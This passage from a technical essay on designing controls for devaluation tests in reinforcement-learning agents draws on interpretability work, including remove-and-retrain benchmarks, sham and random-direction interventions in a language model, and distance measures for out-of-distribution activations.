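The experimenter could try to prevent the disruption instead of measuring it, by including the test conditions in the original training. For instance, some training episodes could run for longer or have no reward signal. These conditions should disrupt an agent less if it has often met them in training.

Training with shut chests could teach the agent a special response to the test conditions. Suppose the chests stay shut in a fifth of training episodes. Keys are useless in those episodes, so a network with memory could learn to try one chest and, if it doesn't open, stop collecting keys. In the test, copy C might then collect ten red keys and copy A eight. Shut chests would no longer confuse the agent, but both counts would be too low to show much about value.

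A better approach is to train the agent so that the unfamiliar condition doesn't predict whether keys are useful. In randomly chosen training episodes, the experimenter could set the reward input to zero while the chests still open and the training algorithm still counts the points. The agent would then have no reason to stop collecting keys when the reward input is missing. Longer episodes could take place in larger mazes with more chests, so that keys remain useful throughout. This approach also has a drawback, because the agent may learn to ignore a missing reward, which would make it harder to devalue an outcome through the agent's memory.

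### Remove and retrain

Researchers who study how networks make decisions have a very similar problem when they test explanation methods, which rank the parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, by their importance to the network's answer. A common test is to delete the top-ranked pixels and measure how much the network's accuracy falls. But an image with missing pixels is also unfamiliar to the network, so accuracy may fall even if the deleted pixels were unimportant.

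Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* with a method called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It deletes the top-ranked pixels from both the training and the test images, then trains new networks from scratch on the altered images.

Training on altered images made a very large difference on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. A network trained and tested on intact images was 76.68% accurate. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in the test images with the average colour, its accuracy fell by about 76 points, to 0.5%. Networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, a loss of only about 13 points.

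Three widely used explanation methods appeared to find important pixels, because deleting the pixels they selected quickly lowered accuracy when the network was not retrained. After retraining, deleting those pixels lowered accuracy less than deleting random ones. Hooker and colleagues also compared the methods with a simple edge detector that does not use the network, and trained five networks for each condition.

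They confirmed the problem with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carried any information. They deleted the features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held steady until all 12 useless features were gone.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one the explanation described, and that deleting an important feature may do no harm if another feature carries the same information. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) expand on the first point in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that when a particular trained network's output changes, the cause is clear, because only the input changed. But the network's response to unfamiliar inputs depends partly on its random starting weights and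 its designers' choices. For example, if a language model never encountered a blank token while learning a task, its answer to a blank can't reflect anything it learned from that task's data.

Their solution resembles training an agent on its test conditions. For every training text, they added a copy with 50% to 95% of the words removed at random. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on intact texts by only 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. It also changed the results of tests on explanations. On a set of yes-or-no questions, deleting the most important words that a random search could find lowered confidence by 55.8 points in an ordinary model and by 31.6 points in a model trained on the added copies.

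### When the alteration gives the answer away

Retraining on altered inputs can also teach a network to use the alteration itself. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues give the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good explanation method marks the object's pixels. When the researchers delete those pixels, they leave a hole on the same side as the object was, so a retrained network can answer correctly from the hole's position.

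The same thing happened with real explanation methods when Rong and colleagues trained networks on only the shapes of the deleted regions, without the original colours. The best network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one that saw complete images. Similarly, an agent that stops collecting keys when it finds a shut chest has learned to use the test condition itself as a cue for what to do.

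Rong and colleagues made the deletions less conspicuous by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Retraining then changed the rankings of explanation methods much less. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the researchers deleted the most important pixels first and 0.94 when they deleted the least important first, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for a fixed fill colour. This is a reason to choose the least noticeable test that will work for agents, such as shut chests that look exactly like ordinary ones.

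The shape of the deleted region causes another problem. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the importance maps that explanation methods produce. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved ROAR scores in 74 or 76 of 81 comparisons, depending on the type of blur, and scores on Rong and colleagues' test in 76 or 78 of 81. Deleting pixels according to a blurred map tends to remove solid patches, which harms recognition more than removing scattered pixels does. On photographs of birds, retrained networks were 71% accurate when half the pixels were missing at random, but 28% accurate when a single rectangle of the same area was missing. A control therefore has to match the pattern of a disturbance as well as its amount. A sham devaluation that spreads its updates over many kinds of room is a poor match for a real devaluation that concentrates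 them on a single kind of chest.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) made missing input familiar to the network while guarding against leaks. It trained a network further on images or texts with random parts missing, chosen without reference to any explanation, and never deleted more during the test than the network had seen missing in training. To check the test, it made a good explanation method progressively worse, so that the correct ranking of the versions was known in advance. The test recovered this ranking better than earlier tests did. An experimenter could apply the same rule to an agent by training it with silent rewards and long episodes before copying it, choosing these conditions independently of which chests will later lose value, and keeping the test within their range. The result would then apply to an agent with this broader training, and might not hold for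 an existing agent without it.

### Sham and random changes inside a language model

Li and colleagues used a sham and a matched disturbance to study activity inside language models. Each model made 15 moves through a maze described in text. Partway through, an unavoidable wind carried it to a tile worth either 15 or −15 points. In some runs, a message gave the destination three moves in advance.

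A language model's internal activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. Li and colleagues subtracted the average activity after bad outcomes from the average after good ones. They called the resulting pattern of increases and decreases, which distinguishes the two, a valence direction (valence means how good or bad something is). They then asked whether the model's choices depended on it.

In runs without an announcement, they first added as much activity along this direction as a bad announcement normally produces. This changed 3.8% of moves in their main model, Qwen3-4B. Almost any disturbance might change some moves, so they repeated the test by adding activity of the same strength along eight random directions. None of these changed more than 1% of moves, so the effect was largely specific to the valence direction.

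They then removed activity along the valence direction in runs with an announcement. If the model used this direction to respond to the announcement, its moves before good and bad outcomes should have become more alike. Those moves differed 31.3% of the time with nothing removed, 30.3% with the valence direction removed, and 31.4% with a random direction removed. So although the valence direction could steer the model, the model's ordinary response to the announcement hardly depended on it at the layer they tested.

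A further test removed directions at three layers at once. Its sham repeated the model's computation without changing anything. Its random controls removed three other directions, using the same amounts at every step as the real treatment. The outcome was the distance between the model's move probabilities before good and bad events, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap:

| Model | Sham | Valence direction removed | Reduction compared with sham | Reduction compared with random removal |
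|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.239 | 0.235 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-4B after maze training | 0.113 | 0.091 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

After training in mazes with rewards, the model depended more on the direction, and removing the direction shrank the distance by about a fifth. In the original model, the estimated effect of removing the direction was more than twice as large when compared with random removal as when compared with the sham. This suggests that random removal slightly increased the distance, although both estimates were small and uncertain.

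The two controls match copies C and B in the key-and-chest test. The repeated computation, like sham devaluation, shows what the model does without the change of interest. The random directions, like the devaluation of round chests, show the effect of a disturbance of similar size aimed elsewhere. Li and colleagues did not run a devaluation test, because the wind was unavoidable and no action had earned its outcome. Their comparison before and after maze training also uses only one training run. Information about the announcement could have affected the model's choices through parts of the network they did not alter.

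### Reading an agent's value estimates

An experimenter can also look inside the agent to help explain a behavioural result. Many agents compute an estimate of future reward, so the experimenter can check whether this estimate falls when the agent approaches a red key. If copy A still collects red keys and its estimate for opening a square chest in the maze is still close to one point, the devaluation has probably not carried over.

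But the value estimate may not influence the agent's actions. In PPO, the training algorithm uses the estimate to adjust the policy, but the agent doesn't use it to choose a move. After devaluation, the estimate could therefore fall while the policy stayed the same. Similarly, Li and colleagues could tell good outcomes from bad ones using a direction that the original model's choices barely depended on.

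An internal measure of value can also show something like a generalization decrement. Li and colleagues found a direction using runs with an announcement, then used it to tell good outcomes from bad ones after the model had read the exact change in its score. In other runs with an announcement, a good outcome scored higher on this direction than a bad one 83% of the time. In runs without an announcement, this fell to 58% (chance is 50%), although the outcomes and the wording of the score were the same.

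### Measuring unfamiliarity

The experimenter could instead measure the distance between the network's internal activity in the test and in training, as Witty and colleagues did with Amidar. A large distance suggests that the test may disrupt the agent, but the experimenter can't tell from it how much of a fall in responding the disruption caused.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common methods for directly altering a network's internal activity often push it outside its normal range. Some of these departures are harmless. For example, if the next layer uses only the sum of two units, raising one by 10 and lowering the other by 10 has no effect on the output. Others activate a normally inactive part of the network, which can change the network's behaviour or produce the expected answer through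 a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether distance can identify the harmful cases. Liu and Chen added pathways to four language models. These pathways stayed inactive on all the ordinary test prompts but could become active when the models' internal activity was altered. The researchers could tell which of 1.4 million alterations had produced the expected answer only through an added pathway by switching the pathways off.

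Two common distance measures did poorly at distinguishing successes that relied on an added pathway from successes that didn't. When Liu and Chen tested them on a task about choosing "he" or "she", the pathway cases were further from normal activity only 21% to 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The figure never rose above 62% on either task. A causal test, which forced later units back into their normal range and measured how much of the model's decision disappeared, worked better. It ranked the cases correctly 82% to 100% of the time when the added pathway pushed individual units out of range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, it was correct 39% to 70% of the time on the three larger models.

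These experiments altered activity inside the networks, whereas a devaluation test changes what an agent observes, so their figures may not apply to devaluation tests. The experiments are still a reason not to treat a small distance as proof that a test does not disrupt the agent. An experimenter can use distance to choose between possible test mazes, then measure the disruption from copy C's behaviour.

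Any measurement of an agent's internals needs the same comparison. Suppose copy A's estimate for approaching a red key drops from 0.8 in the training maze before devaluation to 0.5 in the altered maze. If copy C's estimate also falls to 0.5, copy A's drop is no evidence that it has learned the new value of square chests.
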